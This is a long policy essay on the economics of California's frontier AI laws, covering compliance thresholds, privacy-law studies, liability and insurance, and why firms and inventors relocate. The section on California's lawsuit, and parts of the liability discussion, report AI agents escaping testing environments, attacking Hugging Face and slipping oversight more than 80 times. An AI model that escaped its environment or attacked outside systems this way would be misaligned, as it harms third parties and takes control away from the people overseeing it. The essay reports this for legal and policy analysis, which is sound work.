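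In France, the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, the size at which additional regulations apply. These firms also respond less when demand for their products rises. A successful invention would make such a firm grow and take on the new duties, so inventing is less profitable. Aghion and colleagues fitted an economic model to these patterns and estimated, in the working-paper version, that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. Four-fifths of the loss comes from firms innovating less, and the rest from having too many small firms and too few new ones. The rules reduced only incremental innovation, because firms that did innovate under them tended to try for something more radical.

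SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold could in principle have the same effect, but only over a narrow range of revenue. Rinehart's highest estimate of the cost of complying with New York's similar act is $283,000 a year, calculated at a lawyer's wage. A company that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales would need $1.4 million in additional revenue to cover that cost. Only a company expecting revenue between $500 million and $501.4 million would therefore do better by staying under the threshold, and a company that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in less than two days.

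The zone widens as the cost of the duties rises. If stricter rules cost a company $50 million a year, for example by delaying releases, it would need an extra $250 million of revenue to break even. The same fast-growing company would spend about seven months in the zone. That could affect its plans, although investors who had paid for rapid growth would probably not let it stop growing.

The French finding fits the computing threshold better than the revenue threshold. A laboratory can stop a training run just before 10^26 operations, much as a manager can stop hiring at 49 employees, but revenue is much harder to control precisely. A laboratory whose planned run was slightly over the threshold could trim it with little loss, but one competing against much larger models would fall behind if it stayed below the threshold. Many of the French duties also grow with the workforce, which lowers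 the reward for innovation even in firms far above the threshold. SB 53's costs are mostly fixed, so they should not discourage a company that has already crossed the threshold.

### Studies of AI laws

No sound study yet shows whether a state AI law has changed the number of startups or their funding. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and its heaviest duties fall on so few companies that no statistical method could isolate its effect on them. Studies that compare AI startups in Europe and America since the EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 are hard to interpret because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off an investment boom centered on American laboratories. A European shortfall after that date could have nothing to do with the act.

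Patents are also slow to show the effects of regulation. Tomić and Dragičević, in *In search for a ‘Brussels Innovation Effect’*, examine 4.7 million patent applications around the introduction of the GDPR, the EU's environmental program and the AI Act. They compare the EU with the United States and with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries chosen to match the EU's earlier record. Their method suits the GDPR, which has had years to affect inventors. But the EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024 and phased in its duties after that, and patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, so it is too early to judge the act from patents.

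*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, is an event study of the April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. An event study compares a company's share price return in the days around an announcement with the return that general market movements would predict. Companies with a deeper presence in the EU and faster AI hiring earned higher returns than others when the proposal came out. The effect was stronger for companies with prior compliance experience.

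One explanation is that investors expected the act to keep inexperienced competitors out. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had predicted that the act would raise barriers to entry and make successful companies' profits in the EU more secure. The share-price result is consistent with a burden on newcomers but doesn't establish one, because startups have no traded shares. It also only compares companies with each other, so it doesn't show whether the act raised or lowered the value of the whole sector.

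American evidence on shareholders is also mildly favorable to regulation. According to a summary from the Gies College of Business (2025), William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan studied state and local AI mandates and found that shareholders viewed laws against the misuse of AI favorably. They also found that companies took real steps to comply. Urcan said the evidence showed that firms' risk fell. These are again established companies, mostly users of AI, and their shareholders may welcome a law that keeps managers from misusing it.

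Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, and Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian firms with matched firms elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. The ban lasted about four weeks, too short to destroy much profit, so investors probably feared a longer ban or more restrictions. The result is most relevant to the shutdown orders that California proposed in November 2026. It suggests that part of the cost would fall on businesses that use a model, including startups, and that an order's expected length would matter a great deal.

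There appears to be no sound study of how share prices reacted to SB 1047 or its veto, and a good one would be hard to do. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2024. Google's parent was worth about $2 trillion, and a $10 million penalty under the bill would have been 0.0005% of that value. Share prices often move by 1% in a day for no clear reason, which is 2,000 times as much and would hide the effect of such a penalty. Newsom also vetoed the bill on a Sunday, after weeks of speculation, so investors had guessed at the outcome before they could trade on the news.

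According to the law firm King & Spalding, the European Commission's own research center has written that "only implementation" can show how the AI Act's burdens fall on companies of different sizes. The firm calls this an indictment of passing binding rules before knowing their effects. The same uncertainty also weakens confident predictions that the rules will ruin small companies.

### Where the privacy comparison holds

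Jia and colleagues warn against extending their results to other laws. They note that California's privacy act lets companies collect data until a customer objects, while the GDPR often requires consent first. The GDPR differs even more from a frontier AI law, because it covers nearly every business that handles Europeans' personal data, even a lone developer with one app, while the heaviest frontier duties fall on a handful of companies.

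In the app study's formula, SB 53 leaves the development cost at C₀ and revenue unchanged for a startup that builds on someone else's model, so the condition for launching a product stays the same. The GDPR changed both terms, and the loss of revenue may have been more damaging for companies that relied on advertising. SB 53 doesn't restrict any input that startups need. An exempt startup could still be harmed through its suppliers or investors, but the GDPR studies did not measure harm to exempt firms because the law exempted so few.

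The finding that young companies suffer most would also apply to California's new bills if they extended the duties to such companies. The GDPR is already a reasonable guide to broad laws on how companies use AI. *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, an article by the startup lobbying group Engine, reports that Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed such a bill in 2025 because it would especially burden smaller firms without legal departments. The GDPR evidence supports his objection, but the objection is much weaker against a law with a $500 million revenue threshold.

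A frontier law could increase concentration among the companies it covers. An outside audit costing $1 million would take 0.2% of revenue from a company at the threshold but about 0.0015% from Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. The smaller company would pay more than 130 times as large a share, though both shares are tiny. A competitor below the threshold would pay nothing, which works against concentration. What happened to web vendors would happen here only if customers came to prefer models from companies that publish safety plans, or if a mandate covered every developer.

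Of the effects found in the GDPR studies, the retreat of distant investors is the most likely to reach exempt startups, since an investor may worry about rules that will apply later. The damage may be limited in San Francisco, where many investors work a short drive from the companies they fund. They are more like the domestic European investors, who pulled back less in the first study and showed no statistically significant retreat in the second. Investors from abroad or from other states would be more likely to pull back.

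Companies may react more strongly to some AI safety rules than they did to the GDPR, which regulates how they handle personal data and leaves most other research alone. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* predicted a much stronger reaction to a rule that applied directly to research and development, even before a product was on the market, because research would then probably move out of the EU. The proposed cap on automated AI research is such a rule.

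## Studies of legal liability and innovation

A developer can budget for paperwork costs because they recur every year, but under a liability rule it may pay nothing for a decade and then lose a lawsuit that costs more than all its compliance work. That risk made liability the most disputed part of SB 1047. Most of the useful evidence on how lawsuits affect innovation comes from medical devices, and it shows that lawsuits harm innovation in some cases and help it in others.

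### Expected damages and the limits of wealth

Economists usually start with expected damages, p × L, where p is the yearly chance of an accident and L is what the company would have to pay for it. A company that must pay for the harm it does will spend more on precautions as long as each extra dollar reduces expected damages by more than a dollar. The table below gives an invented example of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. Its last two columns add the cost of the precautions to the expected damages.

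| Precautions | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of accident | Total cost if the company can pay $10 billion | Total cost if it can pay only $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $100 million | $20 million |
| Monitoring of AI agents | $10 million | 0.4% | $50 million | $18 million |
| Monitoring and isolated testing | $30 million | 0.1% | $40 million | $32 million |
| Both, plus outside audits | $60 million | 0.05% | $65 million | $61 million |

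The richer company's total costs include all the harm, so it chooses isolated testing, which is also the best choice for society. The poorer company stops at monitoring, so an accident is four times as likely. A company that could pay only $1 billion would take no precautions. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so even a very rich company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster.

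The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. This is better for careful companies, but a court has to decide what care was reasonable, and frontier AI has few settled practices to compare against. Jurors also judge a company's precautions knowing that an accident happened. A developer that fears being judged in hindsight may spend too much on safety or drop a useful product.

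The strongest reason to expect liability to chill innovation is that a developer facing full liability pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a research tool brings society $100 million of benefits a year and causes $30 million of expected harm, while its developer earns $20 million from it. Society is better off with the tool, but the developer would withdraw it because it would expect to lose money. Supporters of liability can reply that a developer selling to hospitals, for example, could charge more because its customers gain so much, but a developer that gives away its model's weights can't do this.

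The argument for liability is that without it, a developer saves money by skipping precautions while other people bear the harm. Customers can stop buying a bad product, but the victim of an escaped AI agent may never have been a customer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that companies also spend too little on safety because competitors benefit from safety research they did not pay for, laboratories are racing for market share, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

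Liability is mainly meant to make companies careful before accidents happen. Opponents can point out that laboratories also care about their reputations, and that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work voluntarily in 2026, but those pauses came after the accidents.

### Suppliers of medical implants

The most worrying study for startups concerns implants. Around 1990 Vitek, a small company whose jaw implants had failed in many patients, went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Other chemical companies saw that they too could be sued over devices they had neither designed nor sold.

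*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) used a difference-in-differences design to study a natural experiment, a surge in liability risk for companies that supplied polymers to medical implant makers. It found a large fall in implant innovation but no significant change in patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field.

An implant contains very little polymer, so polymer suppliers earned almost nothing from each one, and they had plenty of other customers. Even a small chance of a large lawsuit was enough reason to stop selling to implant makers. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers of implant materials from most such suits.

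A startup that builds on a laboratory's model is in a similar position to an implant maker. If the startup goes bankrupt after an accident, the victims will look for a richer defendant, most obviously the laboratory. Suppose a startup that screens chemicals for drug companies pays a laboratory $50,000 a year, of which $20,000 is profit. If the laboratory estimates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a $1 billion claim, its expected loss is $100,000 a year, and it should refuse the customer even if a frontier law exempted the startup.

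The comparison between polymer suppliers and AI laboratories has limits. Polymer suppliers could stop selling to implant makers and lose little revenue, but business customers are an AI laboratory's main market. A laboratory would be more likely to withdraw from a few dangerous fields, such as biology or computer security, than to stop selling to startups. It could also monitor how a customer uses the model, which a chemical company could not do with a polymer inside a patient.

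### Lawsuits against device makers

Lawsuits against the makers themselves had a milder effect. In a second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo combined records of product liability lawsuits with records of new products from leading medical device companies. After lawsuits, both the defendants and other companies selling the same kind of device became less likely to introduce new products. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies did not patent less.

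Galasso and Luo also found that litigation appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices. Liability seems to have changed which products companies launched more than how much they invented. Fewer launches can be a loss or a gain, depending on whether the missing products were useful or dangerous, which a count of products doesn't show.

The likelihood of lawsuits depended strongly on how much the public could learn about accidents involving a device and on whether federal law overrode state law. SB 53 keeps AI incident reports confidential, so they give injured people little help in building a case. A law that made the reports public would probably lead to more lawsuits, and the burden on developers would then be larger than the few hours needed to write a report. A federal AI law that overrode state claims would probably lead to fewer lawsuits.

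### Doctors and damage caps

Liability can also create demand for new technology if it falls on the users. Galasso and Luo studied American patents from 1985 to 2005 and state laws that capped damages for pain and suffering. The caps mainly helped doctors, who had less to fear from malpractice suits. If lawsuits discourage invention, inventors in states with caps should have patented more.

Crotti (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?*, reports a 14% reduction in medical device patents in states that cap malpractice damages. The reduction was clearest in fields with frequent malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopedics. Caps probably reduce demand for devices that help prevent mistakes, because doctors have less reason to fear lawsuits.

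The study assigned each patent to the state where its inventor lived, although inventors sell devices nationwide. The explanation therefore holds only if inventors respond mainly to nearby doctors. That is plausible, since many device inventors work closely with local surgeons, but relying on this assumption makes the 14% figure less certain than it looks.

For AI, the equivalent would be liability for the hospitals, banks and law firms that use models. If they had to pay for a model's mistakes, they would have reason to buy testing and monitoring tools, which San Francisco startups could sell. Some would instead decide not to use AI. The medical result cannot show which response would be stronger.

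### Light aircraft

The collapse of the American light-aircraft industry is the classic example of liability crippling manufacturers. American companies shipped roughly 18,000 general aviation planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making its small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. Planes last for decades, so the company could face a claim over one it had sold in the 1950s, and it could pass the cost on only to buyers of new planes.

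In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production of piston-engined planes soon afterward, which suggests that liability had kept it from making them. But American shipments were still below 3,000 in 2000, less than a sixth of the 1978 level, so lawsuits were not the only cause of the decline. High interest rates, expensive fuel and a large stock of durable used planes had also hurt sales.

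The manufacturers suffered most from old planes that they could no longer control. A developer that has published a model's weights is in the same position, but a laboratory that runs its model on rented servers can withdraw it. Congress also let people injured on the ground keep their right to sue. A similar compromise for AI would limit claims by a developer's customers, who chose to use the model, but not claims by outsiders.

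### Can the laboratories pay?

Large developers can pay for most accidents. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover more than 100 disasters of $1 billion, the damage threshold in SB 53. The company's cash flow was positive, according to thezvi, who explains that the $80.7 billion net loss reported for the first half of 2026 in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* came from revaluing convertible notes after Anthropic's shares rose.

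Anthropic could not cover the worst disasters with its cash. An engineered disease that killed 100,000 people would do $1 trillion of damage if each life is valued at $10 million, which is more than seven times the cash Anthropic has. The victims might also have to share the company's assets with its suppliers, because it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to thezvi.

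But shareholders would lose more than the cash. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the market is likely to value the company at more than $1 trillion. A disaster large enough to bankrupt Anthropic would wipe out that value, so its owners have a strong reason to prevent one. But liability gives them no more reason to prevent a disaster that does $20 trillion of damage than one that does $2 trillion.

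Smaller laboratories reach the limit of what they can pay much sooner. A company with $600 million in revenue and $1 billion in the bank may be unable to pay for even one disaster of the size SB 53 describes. Under a liability rule, the large developers with the least money would therefore have the weakest incentive to be careful, and they are also the most likely to cut corners to catch up.

### What insurers will cover

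Insurance could fill the gap, but insurers are reluctant to provide it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times in October 2025, reported that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering insuring itself with part of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Anthropic was already using its own money to help fund a $1.5 billion settlement, five times OpenAI's reported cover, in a case that did not involve a catastrophe.

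The market for AI insurance may grow. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares it with the market for insurance against cyberattacks. Ordinary policies once covered cyberattacks without mentioning them, but insurers began to exclude them and a separate market developed. Insurers are now excluding AI risks from ordinary policies and starting to sell specialized ones. Meanwhile, Anthropic has told investors that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all.

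Insurance also weakens the incentive liability is meant to create, because a company has less reason to avoid losses that its insurer will cover, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can try to reduce it by making companies bear the first part of any loss, charging risky companies more, or refusing to insure companies that don't follow safety rules. When these efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes, Trout calls the result a "net regulatory effect". His critics have examples of insurers who won business by charging too little, or who taught companies to comply superficially and hide information.

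Trout thinks insurance works best against rare disasters that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers already punish companies whose products hurt them. He proposes that lawmakers require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer they own together. Each would then have money at stake in the others' safety. His rule would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a company that insures itself brings in no outside money or scrutiny. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject, though he states that it did not pay for the research.

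An insurance mandate would cost small developers more than SB 53 does. If $1 billion of cover cost 2% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the premium would be $20 million. That is 4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and about 0.03% for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. Unless insurers charged according to each company's size and risk, the premium would give companies a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold than SB 53's paperwork does.

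### Certification instead of lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, doubts that lawsuits can govern AI during the transition to advanced systems. Courts hear cases after the harm has occurred and may take years to decide them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he estimates that a given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, and notes that developers update models almost weekly. A 2029 verdict on a 2026 model would set out what developers should have done with a technology they no longer use.

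Ball would let developers join a private certification system. The government would authorize and oversee several private bodies, which would compete on cost and methods. Each body would check that its members met a heightened standard of care. In return, members could not be sued under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, when customers misused their models.

This would remove most of the risk that led polymer suppliers to stop supplying implant makers. A certified laboratory could sell to the chemical-screening startup without expecting to pay damages for the startup's misdeeds. However, some victims could no longer sue the only company able to compensate them. Certifiers paid by developers may also compete by being lenient, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

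The protection in Ball's system covers only misuse by customers, and it leaves consumer protection laws in place. When a laboratory's own agents escape during testing, no customer has misused anything. California's suit against OpenAI could therefore go ahead even if OpenAI had joined the system.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers a community.

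Bonta's unfair competition theory is mainly that OpenAI broke its assurances to the public. He alleges that OpenAI said it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and gave his investigators little beyond published material.

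California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI requires the court to weigh harm against benefit. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarizes the state's argument that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. In an earlier California nuisance suit, over lead paint in homes, three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Other states' courts have been less receptive. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

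OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He told the Associated Press that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

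The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI develops and tests models and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. NPR described the request as monetary damages, but civil penalties go to the government, not to victims such as Hugging Face.

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would owe $400,000 in total. If the court counted one violation for each person OpenAI misled, they would owe $5 billion for a million users. No compliance department can budget for a penalty that might vary by a factor of more than 10,000. An order restricting tests could cost more than $400,000 within hours if it left expensive chips idle.

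None of this required an AI statute. The veto of SB 1047 left developers subject to older and vaguer laws, though opponents of the bill sometimes argued as if a veto would spare developers from liability. A special statute could raise their exposure by setting higher penalties, or lower it by specifying which precautions were enough.

Private groups are using the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other organizations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent continued harm. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property. They also cannot win damages under it, so the danger to the companies is a court order restricting their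 work.

Moving out of California would give an AI company little protection from lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, more than five months before California did. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum. At least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by November, according to the Associated Press. These suits depend on where a company's customers and victims are, so a laboratory that moved from San Francisco to Miami would face the same claims from the same states.

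## Studies of why firms and skilled workers change states

A company can be sued where its customers are, but income taxes, rents and many workplace rules depend on where its employees work. Economists have measured how strongly firms and skilled workers respond to such costs, and how much researchers gain by working near others in their field. Both affect whether an AI laboratory would leave San Francisco. None of the studies is about a safety rule, so applying them to a law like SB 53 requires some assumptions.

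### Two counts of departing headquarters

The best-known count of companies leaving California comes from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Vranich and Ohanian (2022), in *Why Company Headquarters Are Leaving California in Unprecedented Numbers*, listed 352 companies that moved their headquarters to another state between 2018 and 2021. The annual number rose from 75 in 2020 to 153 in 2021. Texas received 132 of the 352. San Francisco County lost 52, the most after Los Angeles County, which lost 80. Vranich and Ohanian blamed high taxes, regulation, lawsuits, energy prices and the cost of housing.

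*Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?* (Bohn, Neumark and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonpartisan Public Policy Institute of California, reports that the state lost 1,250 headquarters on net between 2011 and 2021, or 2.3% of more than 53,000. The figures come from a commercial database of business establishments across the United States.

The calmer study actually counted more departures:

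| | Vranich and Ohanian | Bohn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | News reports and company filings | Database of business establishments |
| Departures in 2021 | 153 | Over 400 |
| Arrivals in 2021 | Not counted | Just under 200 |
| Companies with a single site | Included | Excluded |

The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the departures with. Vranich and Ohanian compared each year's departures with the year before and saw an acceleration. Bohn and colleagues subtracted arrivals from departures and divided the result by the number of headquarters in the state. They also found a worsening trend. In 2011, about 240 headquarters left and almost 230 arrived, a net loss of roughly 10. The annual net loss later grew to more than 200, but even that is about 0.4% of the state's headquarters.

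Vranich and Ohanian say their count is too low because small private companies can leave unnoticed. They also left out the clients of Spectrum Location Solutions, Vranich's firm, which advises companies on where to locate. His business gives him an interest in the subject, but also knowledge of moves that newspapers never report.

Bohn and colleagues checked part of the Hoover list against their own data. Seven of the 11 largest moves matched. One of the other four was the chip equipment maker KLA, which had opened a second headquarters in Michigan and kept the one in California. In a random sample of 30 companies from the full list, only five matched. Twelve had a single site, and six did not appear in the database. Yamaha's American motor business, also in the sample, had not moved its headquarters at the time, but UC Irvine's *Yamaha HQ leaving California for Georgia* (2026) reports that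 it is leaving now. David Neumark, one of the PPIC economists, does not think that move is a sign of a deeper crisis.

Bohn and colleagues conclude that the Hoover list overstates headquarters moves. That is true under their definition, which counts a headquarters only if it directs other company sites. But a young startup usually has one office, so the definition leaves it out even though the whole company leaves when it moves. A city worried about losing startups would want to count those companies.

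The PPIC figures also need some caution. The institute corrected its brief in July 2026 after finding errors in the data. Bohn and colleagues originally reported a net loss of 789 headquarters and 7,250 new ones over the period. The corrected figures are 1,250 and 23,800. The institute says its conclusions stand, and the share of headquarters lost is small in both versions, but the count of new headquarters more than tripled, so it is hard to treat as exact.

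### What stays when a headquarters goes

California lost about 83,200 headquarters jobs on net to these departures over the decade, or 3.6% of all such jobs. That is about 67 jobs for each headquarters lost. Companies that moved their headquarters kept their other Californian branches, and employment there did not fall relative to companies that stayed. This weakens the Hoover Institution's claim that centers of innovation move along with the headquarters of technology companies. If an AI laboratory behaved like the average company in the PPIC data, it would keep its Californian research offices open.

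Openings and closures also matter far more than moves. For every headquarters California lost on net through moves, about 13 closed and 19 opened. New headquarters start small and closing ones tend to be large, so an opening usually adds fewer jobs than a closure removes. An older PPIC study found that relocation was a very small part of job change in every industry. According to Claremont McKenna College, which cites the UCLA Anderson Forecast, 69 companies in the S&P 500 had their headquarters in California in 2026, two more than a decade earlier. The Bay Area had 49, as many as New York State.

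Headquarters moves may be a poor measure, though, because a company can stay and hire elsewhere. Fiscal Reality Check's *California's Anchor Firms Are Hiring. Just Not in California* (2026) followed 23 large public companies with a strong presence in California, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Their California workforce grew from about 301,000 in 2015 to 390,000 in 2026, but their total US workforce grew faster, so California's share fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. If each company had kept its 2015 share, California would have about 62,900 more of these jobs.

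The article, which argues against a proposed wealth tax, also gives a much larger figure, 234,000 missing jobs. This figure depends on the untested assumption that other companies in the same two sectors behaved like the 23. The article acknowledges that a falling share doesn't identify a cause. Meta's Californian share fell from 59% to 44% while its founder lived in Palo Alto for nearly the whole period. The steepest decline came between 2019 and 2023, before California had any frontier AI law.

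A company may also spread to other states because it is growing. PPIC researchers found in 2007 that the share of jobs that Californian companies kept in the state fell from 73% to 67% during the boom of the late 1990s, then recovered to 70% by 2004. They thought it implausible that companies were fleeing a state whose economy was growing strongly. The recent decline has lasted much longer, so this explanation fits it less well. Slow dispersal of this kind is a more realistic danger for San Francisco than a sudden exodus, and a list of departed headquarters would not show it.

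### Young companies move more often

Startups are more mobile than the companies in the PPIC data. Bryan and Guzman (2021), in *Entrepreneurial Migration*, used business registrations to follow startups with high growth potential and found that 6.6% moved to another state within five years. That is about 1.3% a year, compared with the 0.5% to 0.8% of California's headquarters that left in a typical year. Founders start companies mostly in a few places, but more startups move out of hubs such as Silicon Valley and Boston than move in.

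Bryan and Guzman ranked cities by revealed preference, using startups' moves between them. If startups move from San Francisco to Austin more readily than the reverse, Austin ranks higher. Startup hubs and university towns ranked low. The more promising startups moved to business-friendly cities with lower taxes, while less ambitious ones preferred places with low taxes and pleasant surroundings.

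This is the best evidence for the opponents of regulation, because it suggests that promising young companies care about how a state treats business. But "business-friendly" covers many policies, and a founder who likes Austin's taxes and cheap offices may not care about a reporting duty that starts at $500 million in revenue. The ranking is also based on companies that moved, while more than 93% stayed in their state.

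By contrast, *Go West Young Firm* found that startups that moved to Silicon Valley performed much better afterward, while moves to many other American regions had no measurable effect. Startups that left weak regions for strong ones gained the most. Local patenting predicted the gains better than venture capital did, which suggests that the movers benefited from being near inventors as well as investors.

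The two findings can both be true. A company that has already hired its engineers and found its investors may benefit less each year from being in Silicon Valley while still paying its rents, so it leaves. A newcomer from a small city gets those benefits for the first time. Even an old AI laboratory is more like the newcomer if it keeps recruiting researchers from its neighbors.

### How firms and scientists respond to taxes

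State taxes are the closest measurable substitute for regulatory cost, because states change them often and by known amounts. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) studied star scientists, the small group of inventors with the most patents. It used patents filed from 1976 to 2010 to track where they lived each year, and compared movement between pairs of states as the states' taxes changed.

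Moretti and Wilson estimated a long-run elasticity of 1.8 for personal income tax. This means that if a tax cut lets scientists keep 1% more of their income in Texas relative to California, the number who move from California to Texas each year eventually rises by about 1.8%, for example from 100 to about 102. The elasticity for corporate tax was 1.9. The effect was small at first and grew over time.

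One of Moretti and Wilson's results directly tests the reasoning behind the relocation condition, that moving saves money only if the cost depends on where the company works. Some states tax a company's profit according to where its sales are, so moving its staff hardly changes the bill. In those states, they found that corporate tax had no effect on where star scientists went. California has taxed most companies this way since 2013. Safety rules that apply according to where a company sells should have equally little effect on where people work.

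Companies respond to tax, as scientists do. *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity* (Giroud and Rauh, 2019) compares ordinary corporations, which pay corporate tax, with partnerships and similar firms, whose owners pay personal income tax on the profits. Corporations cut jobs and sites in a state when its corporate tax rose but did not react to its personal tax, while partnerships reacted to personal tax but not to corporate tax. This pattern is convincing evidence that the taxes caused the cuts, because a local recession that coincided with a tax rise would have hurt both kinds of company.

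The response is modest. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Giroud and Rauh report that a one-percentage-point change in a state's corporate tax rate changes the number of sites per corporation there by about 0.4%, and employment by a similar proportion. About half of that effect comes from companies shifting activity to or from other states. The responses were strongest in industries whose work does not tie them to a place. Giroud and Rauh explain that they used only companies active in more than one state, so the results describe established businesses and leave out most startups.

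Their estimate allows a rough conversion from compliance costs to jobs. For a laboratory with $500 million in revenue, $100 million in profit and 1,000 employees in California, the highest estimate of yearly paperwork costs under the RAISE Act, $283,000, is equivalent to a tax of about 0.28 percentage points on profit. If the laboratory reacted to paperwork as companies react to tax, it would cut its Californian staff by a little over 0.1%, or one person. A rule that cost a tenth of its profit would be like a ten-point tax, and by the same arithmetic it would cut 40 or 50 jobs.

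The second result is much less reliable, because states rarely change their tax rates by ten points at once. Taxes also don't forbid anything, so these studies can't show how a laboratory would respond to a cap on automated research. The general studies don't isolate the effect of regulation either. Bohn and colleagues found that departing headquarters tend to go to states with lower taxes and less regulation, but their index combines the two in a single score and includes nothing about AI safety.

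Researchers who try to fill the gap will have trouble with timing. Vranich and Ohanian report that companies often plan a relocation for one to three years before announcing it, so moves prompted by SB 53 would only now be starting to appear. According to the Hoover Institution, a proposed California ballot initiative would also impose a one-time 5% tax on wealth above $1 billion, applying to people who were residents of the state on January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. Most billionaire founders who left in late 2025 therefore stood to avoid at least tens of millions of dollars in tax if the initiative passed, which gave them a reason to leave that was unrelated to AI.

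### What researchers gain from a cluster

A laboratory that left would mainly lose agglomeration, the advantage of being near many others in the same field. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, measured this advantage for 109,846 inventors. The ten largest computer-science clusters in the United States contain 69% of the field's inventors.

Moretti followed the same inventors over time and found that they produced more patents, and better ones, after moving to a larger cluster. Comparing San Francisco's inventors with Ohio's would prove little, because productive people may simply prefer big clusters. Even when the same inventors are followed, a local boom could make a cluster grow and its inventors more productive at the same time, so Moretti made a second estimate using companies with laboratories in several cities and got a statistically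 similar result.

According to Route Fifty (2019), a top inventor produces 0.66% more patents a year in a cluster that is 10% larger. Clusters differ greatly in size, so a computer scientist who moves from a median cluster to one at the 75th percentile becomes 12% more productive. Moretti calculated that the United States would produce about 11% fewer patents if its inventors were spread evenly across cities.

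A single large employer can account for much of a cluster's benefit. Route Fifty reports that Microsoft's presence raises the productivity of other computer-science inventors in Seattle by more than 8%. If OpenAI or Anthropic has a similar effect in San Francisco, its departure would also hurt neighboring companies. The departing company would have no reason to consider that loss when deciding whether to leave, so California could lose more from the move than the company would.

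### A rough price for leaving San Francisco

A laboratory does not need to be in California for computing power, since its engineers can already use data centers in other states. Other new facilities also tend to be built elsewhere. In a 2020 count cited by Vranich and Ohanian, which included factories, data centers and distribution centers, Texas had 781 new projects and California had 103. A laboratory's location therefore depends mainly on where its researchers work.

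Moretti's result implies that a researcher's output is roughly proportional to S^0.066, where S is the size of the cluster. A laboratory that moves to a cluster one-fifth the size of San Francisco's would keep about 90% of its researchers' output (0.2^0.066 ≈ 0.90).

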